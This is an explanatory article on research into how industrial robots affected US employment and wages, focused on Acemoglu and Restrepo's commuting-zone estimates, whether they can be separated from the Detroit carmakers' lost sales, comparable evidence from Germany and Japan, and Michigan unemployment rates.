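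Automating a task has two opposite effects on the demand for labour. Demand falls when machines take over tasks that workers did, which is called the displacement effect. The productivity effect raises demand, because automation lowers costs and expands output. If robots make car bodies cheaper, the carmaker can cut prices, sell more cars and hire more people for final assembly. Customers who save money on a car can also spend it elsewhere, which creates jobs in other industries.

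The balance depends largely on how much money the robot saves. Suppose welding a body by hand costs $100. A robot that does it for $95 displaces the welders but barely makes the car cheaper, so it creates few new jobs. If the robot does it for $30, it displaces the same welders but frees $70 for lower prices, higher profits or more production. In the model, automation therefore reduces employment when the savings are small and can increase it when they are large enough.

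The model also includes a composition effect, in which industries that automate grow at the expense of others. This changes total employment if some industries use more labour than others. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect this effect to be small, because labour-intensive industries were hardly more likely than others to adopt robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's industry data suggest that robots displaced workers. Across 19 American industries between 1993 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of about 0.9 percent in total wages and 0.8 percent in employment, relative to other industries. Value added grew faster in the industries with more robots, so those industries were not simply in decline. Nineteen industries are too few to prove much, and Acemoglu and Restrepo treat these results mostly as descriptive.

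In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) followed individual Dutch employees from 2009 to 2020. They found that robot adoption lowered earnings and employment among directly affected workers, such as blue-collar workers with routine tasks, while those affected only indirectly gained.

According to the model, investment in equipment that doesn't take tasks away from people should, unlike investment in robots, make workers more productive and give companies a reason to hire more of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this by adding the growth of total capital and of computer equipment to their comparison. Neither reduced local employment, and the estimated effect of robots barely changed.

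That test doesn't rule out job losses from other machinery, because total capital also includes buildings and machines that displace nobody, and the effect of a labour-saving press could disappear in the average. The estimate for robots may also include the effects of other machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge in *Robots and Jobs* (2017), an earlier version of the study, that their figures describe the joint effect if factories adopted other labour-saving technology along with robots.

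### Predicting where the robots went

Nobody had counts of robots by commuting zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted them from each zone's industries. Exposure to robots is the robot growth a commuting zone would be expected to see, given which industries it housed at the start:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs in 1970 × industry's adjusted robot growth)

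adjusted robot growth = (robots in 2007 − robots in 1993) ÷ workers in 1990 − output growth × (robots in 1993 ÷ workers in 1990)

The second formula gives robots per thousand workers if workers are counted in thousands. Its last part subtracts the robots that an industry would have added just by expanding. In an invented example, an industry had 100,000 workers in 1990, and its robots increased from 200 in 1993 to 1,200 in 2007, or by 10 per thousand workers. Its output grew by 50 percent, so with unchanged methods it would have needed 100 more robots, or one per thousand workers. Its adjusted robot growth is therefore nine per thousand workers. If no other industry used robots, a zone with 20 percent of its jobs in this industry would have an exposure of 1.8, and a zone with 2 percent would have an exposure of 0.18.

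The adjustment usually makes little difference, because most industries had few robots in 1993. The raw increase in robots per worker accounts for 96 percent of the differences between industries.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used a shift-share design, which predicts local shocks from national or foreign industry trends and each area's starting mix of industries. They measured that mix with job shares from 1970 because robots could hardly have affected them yet. Shares from 1990 would have reflected the robots of the 1980s and any temporary slump in a local industry.

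The robot numbers come from the International Federation of Robotics, and the growth figures are averages for Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. American data would have been risky to use because an American industry's troubles can affect how many robots it buys. Carmakers might automate because their unions have won higher wages, or put off buying robots because of a recession in Detroit. The wages or the recession could then be the cause of a link between robots and jobs. A Swedish factory's robot purchases are unlikely to depend on a recession in Michigan, so they are better evidence of what the technology had made possible.

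The five countries were also ahead of the United States in robotics, partly because their populations were ageing faster and middle-aged production workers were scarcer. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its experience might have little relevance to American factories. Another reason to use European data was that the federation has published American figures by industry only since 2004.

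Even with European data, the method can overstate the harm from robots. If a worldwide change hurt carmakers on both continents and also pushed them to automate, the estimated effect of robots would include the damage from that change.

The formula also treats all auto manufacturing as one industry, so it assigns the same robot growth per worker to a town that welds car bodies and a town that makes wiring by hand. This is a serious simplification for Michigan, where most auto workers make parts.

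Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their predictions against the locations of robot integrators, the companies that install and program robots, and found more integrators in more exposed zones. But Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023) used the Census Bureau's survey of individual factories and found places with far more robots than their industries and manufacturing employment would predict. These "Robot Hubs" tend to have more integrators and higher union membership. Exposure therefore predicts reasonably well where robots went on average, but it can be far off for a single city.

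### Comparing 722 commuting zones

The study covers 722 commuting zones, which together make up the continental United States. For each one, Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated how much employment and wages changed between 1990 and 2007, and estimated how that change varied with exposure:

change in employment ratio = b × exposure + effects of the control variables + unexplained part

The number b is how much further employment fell in a zone with one more unit of exposure. The employment ratio here counts only private-sector employees, not government workers or the self-employed. The study compared wage changes within groups of the same sex, age, education and race, so that average pay would not appear to rise just because low-paid workers had lost their jobs. The period studied ends in 2007 to keep the financial crisis from affecting the results.

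The control variables allow for other reasons why some zones did worse than others. They include region, the population's size, age, education and ethnic make-up, and the importance of manufacturing in 1990. The fullest version also controls for competition from Chinese imports and for the share of routine jobs, which computers might have replaced. The table shows how the estimates change as these controls are added.

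| Comparison, 1990-2007 | Employment ratio, points per unit of exposure | Standard error | Hourly wages, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for region only | −0.45 | 0.09 | −1.22 |
| Plus population characteristics | −0.41 | 0.08 | −1.02 |
| Plus manufacturing | −0.43 | 0.06 | −0.87 |
| Plus Chinese imports and routine jobs | −0.45 | 0.06 | −0.88 |
| Same, without the ten most exposed zones | −0.57 | 0.14 | −0.78 |
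| Same, counting all zones equally | −0.52 | 0.12 | −0.93 |

All rows except the last give more weight to zones with more people. The standard error measures statistical uncertainty, and the true figure probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. For the main result of −0.45, that gives a range from about −0.33 to −0.56.

The estimated effect of robots on employment changes little when controls are added, which suggests that exposure to robots doesn't just reflect an ageing population or Chinese competition. The estimate does depend on a separate control for the textile, paper and printing industries. These industries used few robots but lost many jobs for other reasons, so zones that specialised in them had low exposure and poor job growth. Without this control, the estimated effect is about 30 percent smaller.

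Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that the more exposed zones had not been on a different employment trend between 1970 and 1990.

### Why the local estimate is 0.39 and not 0.45

The table measures exposure to robots using European robot growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that each additional unit of this exposure went with 1.15 more American robots per thousand workers. Dividing the estimates by 1.15 therefore gives the effect of one more American robot per thousand workers, which is 0.39 percentage points for employment, down from 0.45, and 0.77 percent for wages, down from 0.88.

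This step relies on American industry figures that cover only 2004 to 2007, which Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled up to represent 14 years. Another way of filling the gap gave almost the same result, 0.40 points, but it also had to estimate the 1990s from the later pattern.

The estimated fall of 0.39 points implies a loss of about 6.5 jobs per robot. It means 3.9 fewer jobs per thousand people for each additional robot per thousand workers. Because many people don't work, one robot per thousand workers equals about 0.6 robots per thousand people, and 3.9 divided by 0.6 is 6.5. The published paper gives the loss as about six jobs per robot, and MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* gives it as 6.6.

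Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of about three people, but the estimate of six lost jobs also includes jobs outside factories. When factory workers lose their pay, they spend less at local shops, restaurants and builders, and those businesses cut jobs too. Manufacturing accounted for 0.16 of the 0.45-point fall in the main estimate, or just over a third, which implies that each robot eliminated a little over two factory jobs and about four others nearby.

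Anyone who multiplies six jobs by the number of robots in car plants will therefore greatly overstate how many auto workers those robots replaced.

### Why the national loss per robot is smaller

Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimates are about half as large as their local ones. One more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the national population with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers, or about 120,000 robots. The estimate implies that this increase eliminated 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot.

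The local comparison measures only how far one place falls behind another. Suppose robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, and people in Florida spend what they save on cars at local restaurants. Employment falls by 3 points in Michigan and rises by 1 point in Florida, so the gap between them grows by 4 points. If we assumed that nothing changed in Florida, we would conclude that Michigan lost 4 points, an average loss of 2 points across the two states if they are equally large. The true average loss is 1 point. Profits from robots also go to shareholders all over the country, who spend much of the money far from the factory.

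A comparison between zones cannot show these shared gains, because the gains also reach the zones used as the benchmark. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead calculated them with their model. They assumed that robots cut the cost of a task by 30 percent and that areas trade goods easily with each other, took several other values from earlier research, and chose the rest so that the model reproduced their local estimates.

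The national figure is therefore much less certain than the local one. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that reasonable changes to the assumed values make little difference to it. But their 2017 version put the national effect at 0.34 points and 5.6 jobs per robot, and by 2020 their estimate of national job losses per robot had fallen by about 40 percent. The local effect barely changed from the 2017 figures of 0.37 points and 6.2 jobs per robot, so the revision must have come mainly from the model.

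Even the local effect of robots was smaller than that of Chinese imports over the same period. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the growth in those imports lowered the employment ratio by about 1 percentage point, about two and a half times as much as robots did. This comparison covers the whole economy. In the auto industry, robots could easily have had the larger effect, because car plants used so many of them and competed with relatively few Chinese products.

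The estimates also depend on the years studied. Extending the study to 2014 reduces the local employment effect to 0.25 points, or about four jobs per robot, and increases the wage effect to 1.13 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that some jobs may have come back as wages in the affected areas continued to fall. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method and found no employment decline in exposed zones between 2004 and 2016.

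### Who stopped working

The job losses were concentrated among machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials, as the model would predict. Each unit of exposure lowered the employment ratio by 0.57 points for men and 0.34 points for women. Men's losses were mostly in manufacturing, while women lost more jobs outside it, which fits with job losses spreading from factories to local services.

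Acemoglu and Restrepo found no group that gained from robots. They were surprised to see no benefit even for people with master's degrees or doctorates, who have often benefited from computers. Wages fell most clearly in the lower third of the pay scale. Among people without a college degree, they fell for all but the best paid.

About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs left the labour force, and a quarter were officially unemployed. Exposed zones also had more people claiming retirement and disability benefits. A city's unemployment rate would therefore leave out most of the job losses that this study attributes to robots.

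Some people may have moved away as well. In one version of the comparison, each additional robot per thousand workers reduced total employment by 2 percent, and a quarter of that reduction came from a smaller population. The estimated effect on migration was imprecise and did not appear in every version.

### What the estimate implies for Detroit

Detroit had the highest exposure of any large city because so many of its people worked in the car industry. It was at the 99th percentile of the 722 zones, about nine robots per thousand workers above West Palm Beach, Florida, which was at the 1st percentile. Multiplying nine by the main estimate gives the implied effect:

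9 × −0.45 ≈ −4 percentage points

By this calculation, robots reduced Detroit's employment ratio by about 4 percentage points between 1990 and 2007, relative to a place with almost no exposure. That is 40 fewer private-sector jobs per thousand people. If Detroit followed the national pattern, about 14 of those jobs would have been in manufacturing. Of the 40 people without jobs as a result, about 30 would have left the labour force and 10 would have been unemployed.

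The nine robots are measured on the European-based scale, so the right multiplier is 0.45, which gives a loss of about 4 points. Using 0.39 would mix two scales and give a loss of 3.5 points. The 2017 version used another scale, on which Detroit's exposure was only 4.87, but its estimate per unit was larger, at −0.75. Those figures imply a gap of about 3.6 points between Detroit and the least exposed areas, so the result for Detroit doesn't depend much on how the exposure measure is built.

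Still, the 4 points are an extrapolation, not a measured loss in Detroit. The middle half of commuting zones, from Omaha at the 25th percentile to Pittsburgh at the 75th, spans only one robot per thousand workers. The calculation assumes that a difference nine times as large has nine times the effect. The first robots in an area might do more or less harm than later ones, and few places have enough exposure to show which. Statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 3 to 5 points.

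The calculation also doesn't use a count of Detroit's robots. The exposure measure implies that Detroit added at least nine robots per thousand workers by 2007, but Brookings' *Where the robots are* puts the total in metropolitan Detroit at 8.5 per thousand in 2015, or just over 15,000 robots. Brookings also estimated this from industry data, so it isn't an independent check, but it suggests that the prediction is too high. One likely reason is that the measure uses job shares from 1970, when car plants employed a larger part of the city's workforce. If Detroit received fewer robots than predicted, the loss was probably smaller than 4 points. But Detroit could instead have more robots than its industries suggest, in which case the loss was probably larger.

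MIT News reports that robots affected employment in Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw more than anywhere else in the country, though that ranking is based on predicted exposure. Acemoglu told MIT News that "the place where the robot issue is most apparent is Detroit", and that whatever happens to car manufacturing has a much greater impact there than elsewhere. Because that includes lost market share and plant closures, it is difficult to separate their effects on Detroit from those of robots.

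Seven of the ten most exposed zones in the 2020 study are in Michigan: Alpena, Detroit, Houghton Lake, Lansing, Mount Pleasant, Saginaw and Sault Ste. Marie. The other three are Defiance and Lorain in Ohio, and Wilmington in Delaware. The 2017 version listed eight zones, of which only Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw were in Michigan. The smaller northern zones joined the list after Acemoglu and Restrepo changed how they measured exposure, so their place on it is less certain.

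Without the ten most exposed zones, the estimated loss grows from 0.45 to 0.57 points per unit of exposure, so Michigan's car cities didn't create the national result. If anything, those ten zones lost fewer jobs for their level of exposure than the other 712 would suggest, although the difference is within the margin of error. Applying the larger estimate to Detroit would give a loss of about 5 points, but this would extrapolate even further beyond the places that produced the estimate. Dropping the ten zones also doesn't remove the car industry from the comparison, because many of the remaining zones make cars or parts too.

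## Can the effect of robots be told apart from the other troubles of car-making regions?

Many of the places that received the most robots were also losing jobs because Americans were buying fewer cars from the Detroit Three. Researchers who compare places can easily attribute both kinds of loss to robots. In a footnote to their study, Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the auto industry's share of local jobs explains 67 percent of the variation in exposure to robots between commuting zones, and they acknowledge that other shocks to car-making areas could affect their estimates.

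### How much of the estimate comes from cars

A shift-share estimate is a weighted average of simpler estimates, each of which uses only one industry's share of local jobs to predict where robots went:

overall estimate = sum over industries of (Rotemberg weight × estimate from that industry alone)

An industry has a large Rotemberg weight if it adopted many robots and its share of jobs varies greatly from place to place. The auto industry accounts for between 50 and 90 percent of the total weight, depending on the version of the comparison, and the other 18 industries account for the rest.

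In an invented example, the auto industry has a weight of 70 percent in the overall estimate, and the estimate from car towns alone is a loss of 0.5 points per robot per thousand workers. If 0.3 of those points came from lost car sales, the overall estimate would overstate the harm from robots by 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21 points, which is almost half of Acemoglu and Restrepo's main estimate of 0.45.

Acemoglu and Restrepo split their data into two periods, and the auto industry has a large weight only in the second, from 2000 to 2007. Car plants added robots faster in those years, while the Detroit Three lost 7 percentage points of market share in less than six years. The two changes happened at the same time and largely in the same towns.

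The estimated loss is also larger for 2000 to 2007 alone, at 0.59 points for each additional American robot per thousand workers, compared with 0.39 for the whole period from 1990. Falling sales in Detroit could explain the difference, but the later robots may also have caused larger losses.

### Why European robot data don't solve the problem

Acemoglu and Restrepo's European robot data keep American companies' own reasons for buying robots out of the exposure measure, but they provide only one number for each industry. Suppose two towns are alike except that car plants provide 20 percent of the jobs in one and none in the other. If European car plants added 50 robots per thousand workers, the car town's exposure is 10 (20 percent of 50) and the other town's is zero. Employment in the car town then falls by 4 points relative to the other, entirely because drivers have switched to Toyota.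 The comparison would show a loss of 0.4 points per unit of exposure, although robots caused none of it. With a European figure of 40, the estimated loss would be 0.5 points, and no European figure would give the correct answer of zero.

Using job shares from 1970 may add to the problem. Japanese carmakers had no American factories then, so a town with many auto jobs almost certainly depended on American carmakers. Places in Kentucky and Tennessee that later attracted Toyota and Nissan count as car towns only if they already made cars or parts by then. The towns counted as most exposed to robots are therefore also those that had the most to lose from both imports and transplants. Acemoglu and Restrepo report similar results with job shares from 1990, but the Detroit Three still employed far more people than the transplants then.

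### Robots inside and outside the car industry

If lost car sales explained the result, robots in other industries should appear much less harmful. To check this, Acemoglu and Restrepo split each zone's exposure to robots between car making and all other industries, and estimated both effects together. The table shows the change in the employment ratio, in percentage points per unit of exposure, with standard errors in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two true effects were equal.

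| Comparison, all with full controls | Robots in car making | Robots in other industries | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990-2007 | −0.46 (0.07) | −0.37 (0.12) | 0.42 |
| 1990-2007, counting all zones equally | −0.57 (0.15) | −0.45 (0.13) | 0.47 |
| 1990-2000 and 2000-07 | −0.57 (0.05) | −0.45 (0.18) | 0.54 |
| 1990-2000 and 2000-07, counting all zones equally | −0.77 (0.13) | −0.70 (0.16) | 0.72 |

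The best evidence that Detroit's troubles do not explain the whole result comes from the estimates for other industries. Towns with plastics or electronics factories also lost jobs relative to other places if their industries adopted many robots.

The similarity of the two columns is weaker evidence. In the first row they differ by 0.09 points, and the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.11 for that difference. The true gap could therefore be as large as 0.3 points, and about two-thirds of the car-making estimate would then reflect something other than the normal effect of robots. The car-making estimate is larger in all four rows, but it is smaller when the only controls are for region.

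The second column also partly reflects the car industry. Two of the industries with the most robot growth, metal products and plastics-and-chemicals, supply carmakers. When a car plant closes, a plastics factory two counties away may lose its main customer. The separate measure of car-making exposure accounts for this only if the supplier and the car plant are in the same commuting zone.

The second column also gives an estimate for Detroit that depends less on what happened to car towns. Detroit's exposure was about nine units higher than in the least exposed places, and multiplying nine by the column's 0.37 gives a loss of 3.3 percentage points instead of 4. The statistical uncertainty is much larger, with a range of 1.3 to 5.4 points. The calculation assumes that a robot in a car plant has the same effect on local employment as one in a plastics factory.

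### Were car towns already falling behind?

Acemoglu and Restrepo also ran a pre-trend test, which checks whether the places that later received many robots had already been doing worse. They found almost no relationship between later exposure and employment growth from 1970 to 1990 (0.006 points per unit of exposure, with a standard error of 0.07). The result is less clear when all zones count equally, because that estimate is −0.22 with a standard error of 0.15, so it doesn't rule out a substantial earlier decline.

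The test makes it unlikely that exposed zones were simply continuing a long decline, but it cannot detect trouble that began later. For example, a town that built popular GM models could have been thriving in 1990 and laying off thousands of people in 2005. Acemoglu and Restrepo still estimated a loss of 0.51 points after allowing each commuting zone to have its own steady trend, but this method does not remove a decline that accelerated when robot adoption did.

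The absence of any link before 1990 is also a little surprising, because car towns had already been through a severe slump and strong Japanese competition, and by 1989 American-owned plants in North America had automated about three-quarters of their welding. Neither the competition nor the early robots appear to have slowed employment growth in these towns relative to others. The robots may have been too few to matter, since the United States had only about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, compared with 1.4 in the late 2000s. But the test may also be too crude to detect harm to car towns from any cause.

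### Growing industries and shrinking towns

Robots did not go mainly to industries in decline. From 1992 to 2007, an industry's value added grew about 0.13 percentage points a year faster for each additional robot per thousand workers. Car making, metal products, and plastics and chemicals adopted the most robots, and their value added grew faster than that of other manufacturing industries, by 2 to 4 percent a year.

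This is good evidence against a nationwide collapse in demand for these industries' products, but weak evidence about individual towns. If Toyota expands in Kentucky while General Motors shrinks in Michigan, the industry's value added can rise even as Michigan loses jobs.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also report similar results in two checks that are more relevant to Michigan, one leaving out Detroit and the other comparing commuting zones only with others in the same state. The comparison within states removes the effect of conditions that all of Michigan shared, such as state taxes or labour law, but not the effect of lower GM sales, which hurt Lansing far more than a tourist town such as Traverse City.

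### Separating robots from trade

Chinese imports are the easiest of the other explanations to dismiss. Across the 19 industries in the study, the correlation between robot growth and the growth of Chinese imports is only 0.15, where 1 would mean they moved exactly together. Within manufacturing it is −0.39, so industries that added more robots tended to see less growth in Chinese imports.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson used such differences to separate the effects of trade from those of technology in *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015). For each commuting zone, they measured how much Chinese imports had grown in local industries and what share of local jobs was made up of routine tasks, which computers could take over. They predicted the import growth from Chinese sales to other rich countries, so that changes in American demand would not distort the measure. They then estimated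 both effects in the same comparison.

This worked because imports and computers affected different places. Zones with more import competition lost jobs, especially in factories. In zones with many routine jobs, employment shifted from middle-paid occupations to others but did not fall overall.

The effect of robots is much harder to separate from the effect of the Detroit Three's lost sales, because both affected mostly the same towns. Chinese imports were a minor problem for carmakers, so controlling for them does little to isolate the effect of robots in Michigan. Acemoglu and Restrepo also control for competition that mattered more to the industry, including imports from Mexico, offshoring, and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, and their estimates hardly change. But these controls leave out the transplants, which took more customers from the Detroit Three than imports did between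 2000 and 2005.

### Many places but few industries

A comparison of 722 commuting zones provides less evidence than it would if the zones had unrelated industries. Lansing, Michigan, and Lorain, Ohio, for example, both made cars, so anything that hurt car sales would affect them both.

Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2019), in *Shift-Share Designs*, showed how misleading this can be. They took real job shares and real changes in employment from 2000 to 2007 for the same 722 zones, and combined them with random numbers in place of industry shocks. Because the numbers were random, their true effect on employment was zero. A sound test at the usual 5 percent level should find an effect in about 5 percent of cases. Across 30,000 sets of random numbers, the standard method found an effect in 38 percent of cases. That method allows places in the same state to move together, but treats places in different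 states, such as Lansing, Michigan, and Lorain, Ohio, as unrelated. A simpler method, which treats every zone separately, found an effect in 48 percent of cases.

Adão and colleagues propose a correction that in effect groups places by industry. If every town had only one industry, there would be only as many independent pieces of evidence as industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo use 19 industries, and one of them has most of the weight. The correction works less well when one sector is much larger than the rest. Adão and colleagues still find too many false positives in such cases, though fewer than with the usual methods.

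They also applied the correction to Autor, Dorn and Hanson's study of Chinese imports. The margins of error grew by 23 to 66 percent, but the effects remained statistically significant. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a related correction and found no systematic change in their standard errors, probably because they had already controlled for the most important shocks to other industries.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain Acemoglu and Restrepo's result, even if their margin of error needs a large correction. In the experiment with random numbers, estimates for total employment varied 2.2 times as much as the standard method implied. If their margin of error were too small by the same factor, the plausible range around their estimate of 0.45 points would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. But widening the margin of error would not correct for lost car sales, which would shift the estimate itself.

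Adão and colleagues also state that their method assumes industry shocks are as good as random and independent of each other. With many small industries, other influences tend to cancel out, because some robot-heavy industries have good years while others have bad ones. But when the car industry supplies 50 to 90 percent of the weight, its bad years can dominate the result.

### The Midwest after 2004

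The estimated harm from robots is smaller when the data include years in which car sales recovered, as we would expect if the troubles of the Detroit Three had inflated the earlier estimates. The effect on employment is weaker when Acemoglu and Restrepo's study runs to 2014, and Altindag and colleagues found no decline in employment for 2004 to 2016. However, falling local wages may also have brought some jobs back.

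William Rodgers and Richard Freeman studied 262 metropolitan areas from 2004 to 2017 for The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank. They predicted the number of robots in each area from its industries and American robot counts. They linked these predictions to survey data on people with no more than a high-school education, who should be the most vulnerable. The table shows how one more robot per thousand workers changed the share of each group that had a job. The Midwest here means Michigan, Ohio, Indiana, Illinois and Wisconsin.

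| People with at most a high-school education | Change in employment, points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 16-24, whole country | +1.2 | 0.3 |
| Men aged 25-64, whole country | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Aged 16-24, Midwest | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Aged 25-64, Midwest | +0.1 | 0.2 |
| Aged 16-24, Midwestern manufacturing | −3.5 | 1.3 |
| Aged 25-64, Midwestern manufacturing | +0.1 | 0.5 |

The study's main evidence of harm is the large loss of jobs among young factory workers. Older workers did not lose jobs, which would fit with companies using robots to avoid hiring rather than to dismiss staff. Employment among all young people in the Midwest barely fell, so those who missed out on factory jobs may have found other work, possibly for less pay.

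The Century Foundation also calculates that robots alone would have reduced employment among young, less-educated Midwesterners from 34 to 30 percent between 2009 and 2017, but it rose to 45.5 percent. The projected fall is close to what the manufacturing estimate would imply, whereas the estimate for all young Midwesterners implies a fall of only about 0.3 points. The claim that an economic boom hid large losses across the region therefore has little support.

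The study's robot measure ranks Los Angeles first and Detroit fifth, which suggests that it partly reflects a city's size rather than its dependence on factories that use robots. Timing is another problem, because auto plants were rehiring after the crash while they added robots. Rising car sales could therefore hide harm from robots in this study, just as falling sales could exaggerate it in Acemoglu and Restrepo's.

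### Germany and Japan

German carmakers use more robots than American ones, but did not suffer a comparable loss of customers. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied a version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to 402 German areas between 1994 and 2014. The German car industry added more than 100 robots per thousand workers over this period. The most exposed places were towns with large Volkswagen, BMW and Audi plants.

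Robots had no clear effect on total employment in the German areas. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a 0.07 percent rise in employment, with a standard error of 0.18 percent after the correction that Adão and colleagues recommend. Acemoglu and Restrepo's American estimate amounts to a fall of roughly 1 percent, far outside the German margin of error.

German factories lost jobs too, but Dauth and colleagues estimate that this displacement was about half as large as in the United States. New service jobs, particularly in firms that serve other businesses, offset these losses. Most existing factory workers stayed with their employer and moved to different tasks, while fewer young people began their careers in manufacturing. Workers who had to leave their plant or industry often suffered large pay losses.

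The displacement in German factories suggests that robots can reduce manufacturing employment even when carmakers are doing well. The lack of an overall job loss in Germany is harder to interpret. It could mean the American estimate includes damage from Detroit's lost sales. But Germany also trains and protects workers differently, and Dauth and colleagues found more displacement where unions were weaker. Strong exports may also have hidden some of the harm, since the study controls for trade with China and Eastern Europe but not for German carmakers' success in markets such as the United States.

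Evidence from Japan is more favourable to robots. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024) used changes in robot prices from 1978 to 2017 to study how robots affected employment. Welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, so carmakers had more reason to automate than makers of electrical machinery did. The industries and local areas that benefited most from lower prices added both robots and workers.

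Adachi and colleagues attribute the extra jobs to higher productivity and production. In an earlier draft, they estimated that each 1 percent increase in robots caused by lower prices raised employment by 0.28 percent, according to ITIF (2021), a technology think tank.

Robot prices are a useful starting point because falling prices give companies a reason to automate that doesn't depend on their own sales. But prices may have fallen fastest for industries that were already growing, and Japanese carmakers won many foreign customers during this period. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, notes that Japan adopted robots very early and made its own. Some of the gains may therefore be hard to repeat in a country that imports its robots.

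In these three countries, the estimated effect of robots on jobs is more positive where the national carmakers were more successful. It is negative in the United States, close to zero in Germany and positive in Japan. Researchers may be mistaking changes in car sales for effects of robots, or robots may really eliminate fewer jobs where cheaper production brings in many new orders, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model allows. The studies differ too much in method and period to show which explanation is right.

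### The limits of industry data

The American and German studies rely on the International Federation of Robotics' robot counts for broad industries. In *Robots at Work?*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) examined how much such data can reveal. They reran a well-known study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, which had compared 14 industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity and reduced the share of work done by low-skilled people.

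Five of the 14 industries, including farming, construction and education, had almost no robots. Their robot use rose by an average of 0.08 robots per million hours worked between 1993 and 2007, compared with nearly 2 in manufacturing. Much of the original evidence therefore came from comparing factories with schools and building sites, which differ from factories in many other ways.

When Bekhtiar and colleagues kept only the nine manufacturing industries, the basic productivity estimate fell from 0.66 to 0.02, and the decline in low-skilled work almost disappeared. The productivity effect returned in some estimates after they controlled for the age of each industry's workforce. They found no significant effect on productivity for 2008 to 2015 in either group of industries. A later version of *Robots at Work?* reports that the productivity effect halved when the sample kept only mining and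 manufacturing.

This criticism applies only partly to Acemoglu and Restrepo. They control for each zone's share of manufacturing jobs, so they don't simply compare factory towns with farming areas. When they looked at 13 manufacturing industries alone, each additional robot per thousand workers was still associated with about 0.8 percent less employment. But data on 13 industries cannot distinguish a robot-heavy car plant in Michigan from one in Kentucky. Bekhtiar and colleagues conclude that future studies will need data on individual firms.

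### What would settle the question for Michigan

Researchers would need to compare car and parts plants with each other, because a comparison between car towns and other towns cannot remove the industry's own problems. Some plants added many robots while their products sold well, and others added few while sales collapsed. With enough such plants, a simple model could separate the two causes:

change in a plant's jobs = a × robots added + b × change in demand for its products + unexplained part

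Here a is the effect of robots and b is the effect of demand. A plant's own output would be a poor measure of demand, because robots can lower costs and so increase sales. A better measure would be national sales of the type of vehicle the plant builds. If fuel prices rise and Americans buy fewer large SUVs, every plant that makes them loses orders, however many robots it has.

The most important missing data are yearly robot counts for each plant, with installation dates and the tasks the robots perform. Researchers would also need staffing by department, the models or parts produced, and the amount of work sent to outside suppliers. Without the outsourcing data, researchers would greatly overestimate the jobs lost to robots at a plant that installed them and outsourced seat production in the same year.

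Transplants would make a valuable comparison group because they also use many robots but gained customers while the Detroit Three lost them. If staffing per vehicle fell by similar amounts at Toyota and GM plants that automated the same tasks, lost market share could not explain the fall. Robot prices could also help separate the effects, because when welding robots became cheaper, a Michigan supplier that welded car frames had more reason to automate than one that assembled wiring.

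Plant records alone would not show the effect on a whole town. A factory with new robots may grow by taking orders from a competitor, which then lays people off. Researchers would have to include competing plants and follow workers after they leave a plant. Michigan's unemployment-insurance records could provide some of this data, since employers report each worker's wages, but they don't cover people who move to another state.

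The Census Bureau began to collect some of the missing information when it added questions about robots to its annual survey of factories for 2018. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the answers to identify their Robot Hubs. Linking the answers to payroll records could help explain why Michigan's parts makers have cut almost 25,000 jobs since 2018. For 2000 to 2007, when most of the lasting losses occurred, researchers would need old equipment and staffing records from the carmakers and delivery records from robot suppliers such as Fanuc.

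## What happened to unemployment in Michigan and Detroit?

Michigan's unemployment rate reached 16.5 percent in December 1982 and just over 15 percent in 2009, both times after car sales had collapsed. In the boom between those slumps, it fell below the national rate. By October 2026 it was 5 percent, compared with 4.1 percent nationally, according to The Daily News' *UP jobless rate falls to 4.1% in October* (2026). Carmakers added machinery in good years as well as bad ones, so automation is a poor explanation for swings this large. It may still have raised the rate Michigan returns to after each slump, or pushed people out of the labour force, where they are not counted as unemployed.

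### Two peaks and the boom between them

The table gives unemployment rates in percent. Metropolitan Detroit means the city and its suburbs, six counties with about 45 percent of the state's labour force.

| | US | Michigan | Metropolitan Detroit | City of Detroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | 10.8 | 16.5 | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| 2000 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | about 7 |
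| June 2009 | 9.5 | 15.2 | about 17 | over 25 |
| October 2026 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 | about 10 (estimate for September 2025) |

The Michigan figure for 1982 is a revised number from a state release quoted in JTV's *Michigan's unemployment rate increases to historic level in April as a result of COVID-19 related layoffs*. In the summer of 2009, the television station 6abc still gave the state's record unemployment rate as 16.9 percent, in November 1982. Official series for Detroit and its metropolitan area begin only in 1990, but estimates from the time put the city's rate at roughly 20 percent in 1982.

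The latest figure for metropolitan Detroit is not seasonally adjusted, unlike the state and national ones. Michigan's unadjusted rate for the same month was 4.4 percent, so the Detroit area is doing worse relative to the state than the last row suggests. YCharts' *Detroit, MI Unemployment* lists 25,831 unemployed city residents in September 2025, which is about 10 percent if the city's labour force is around 250,000.

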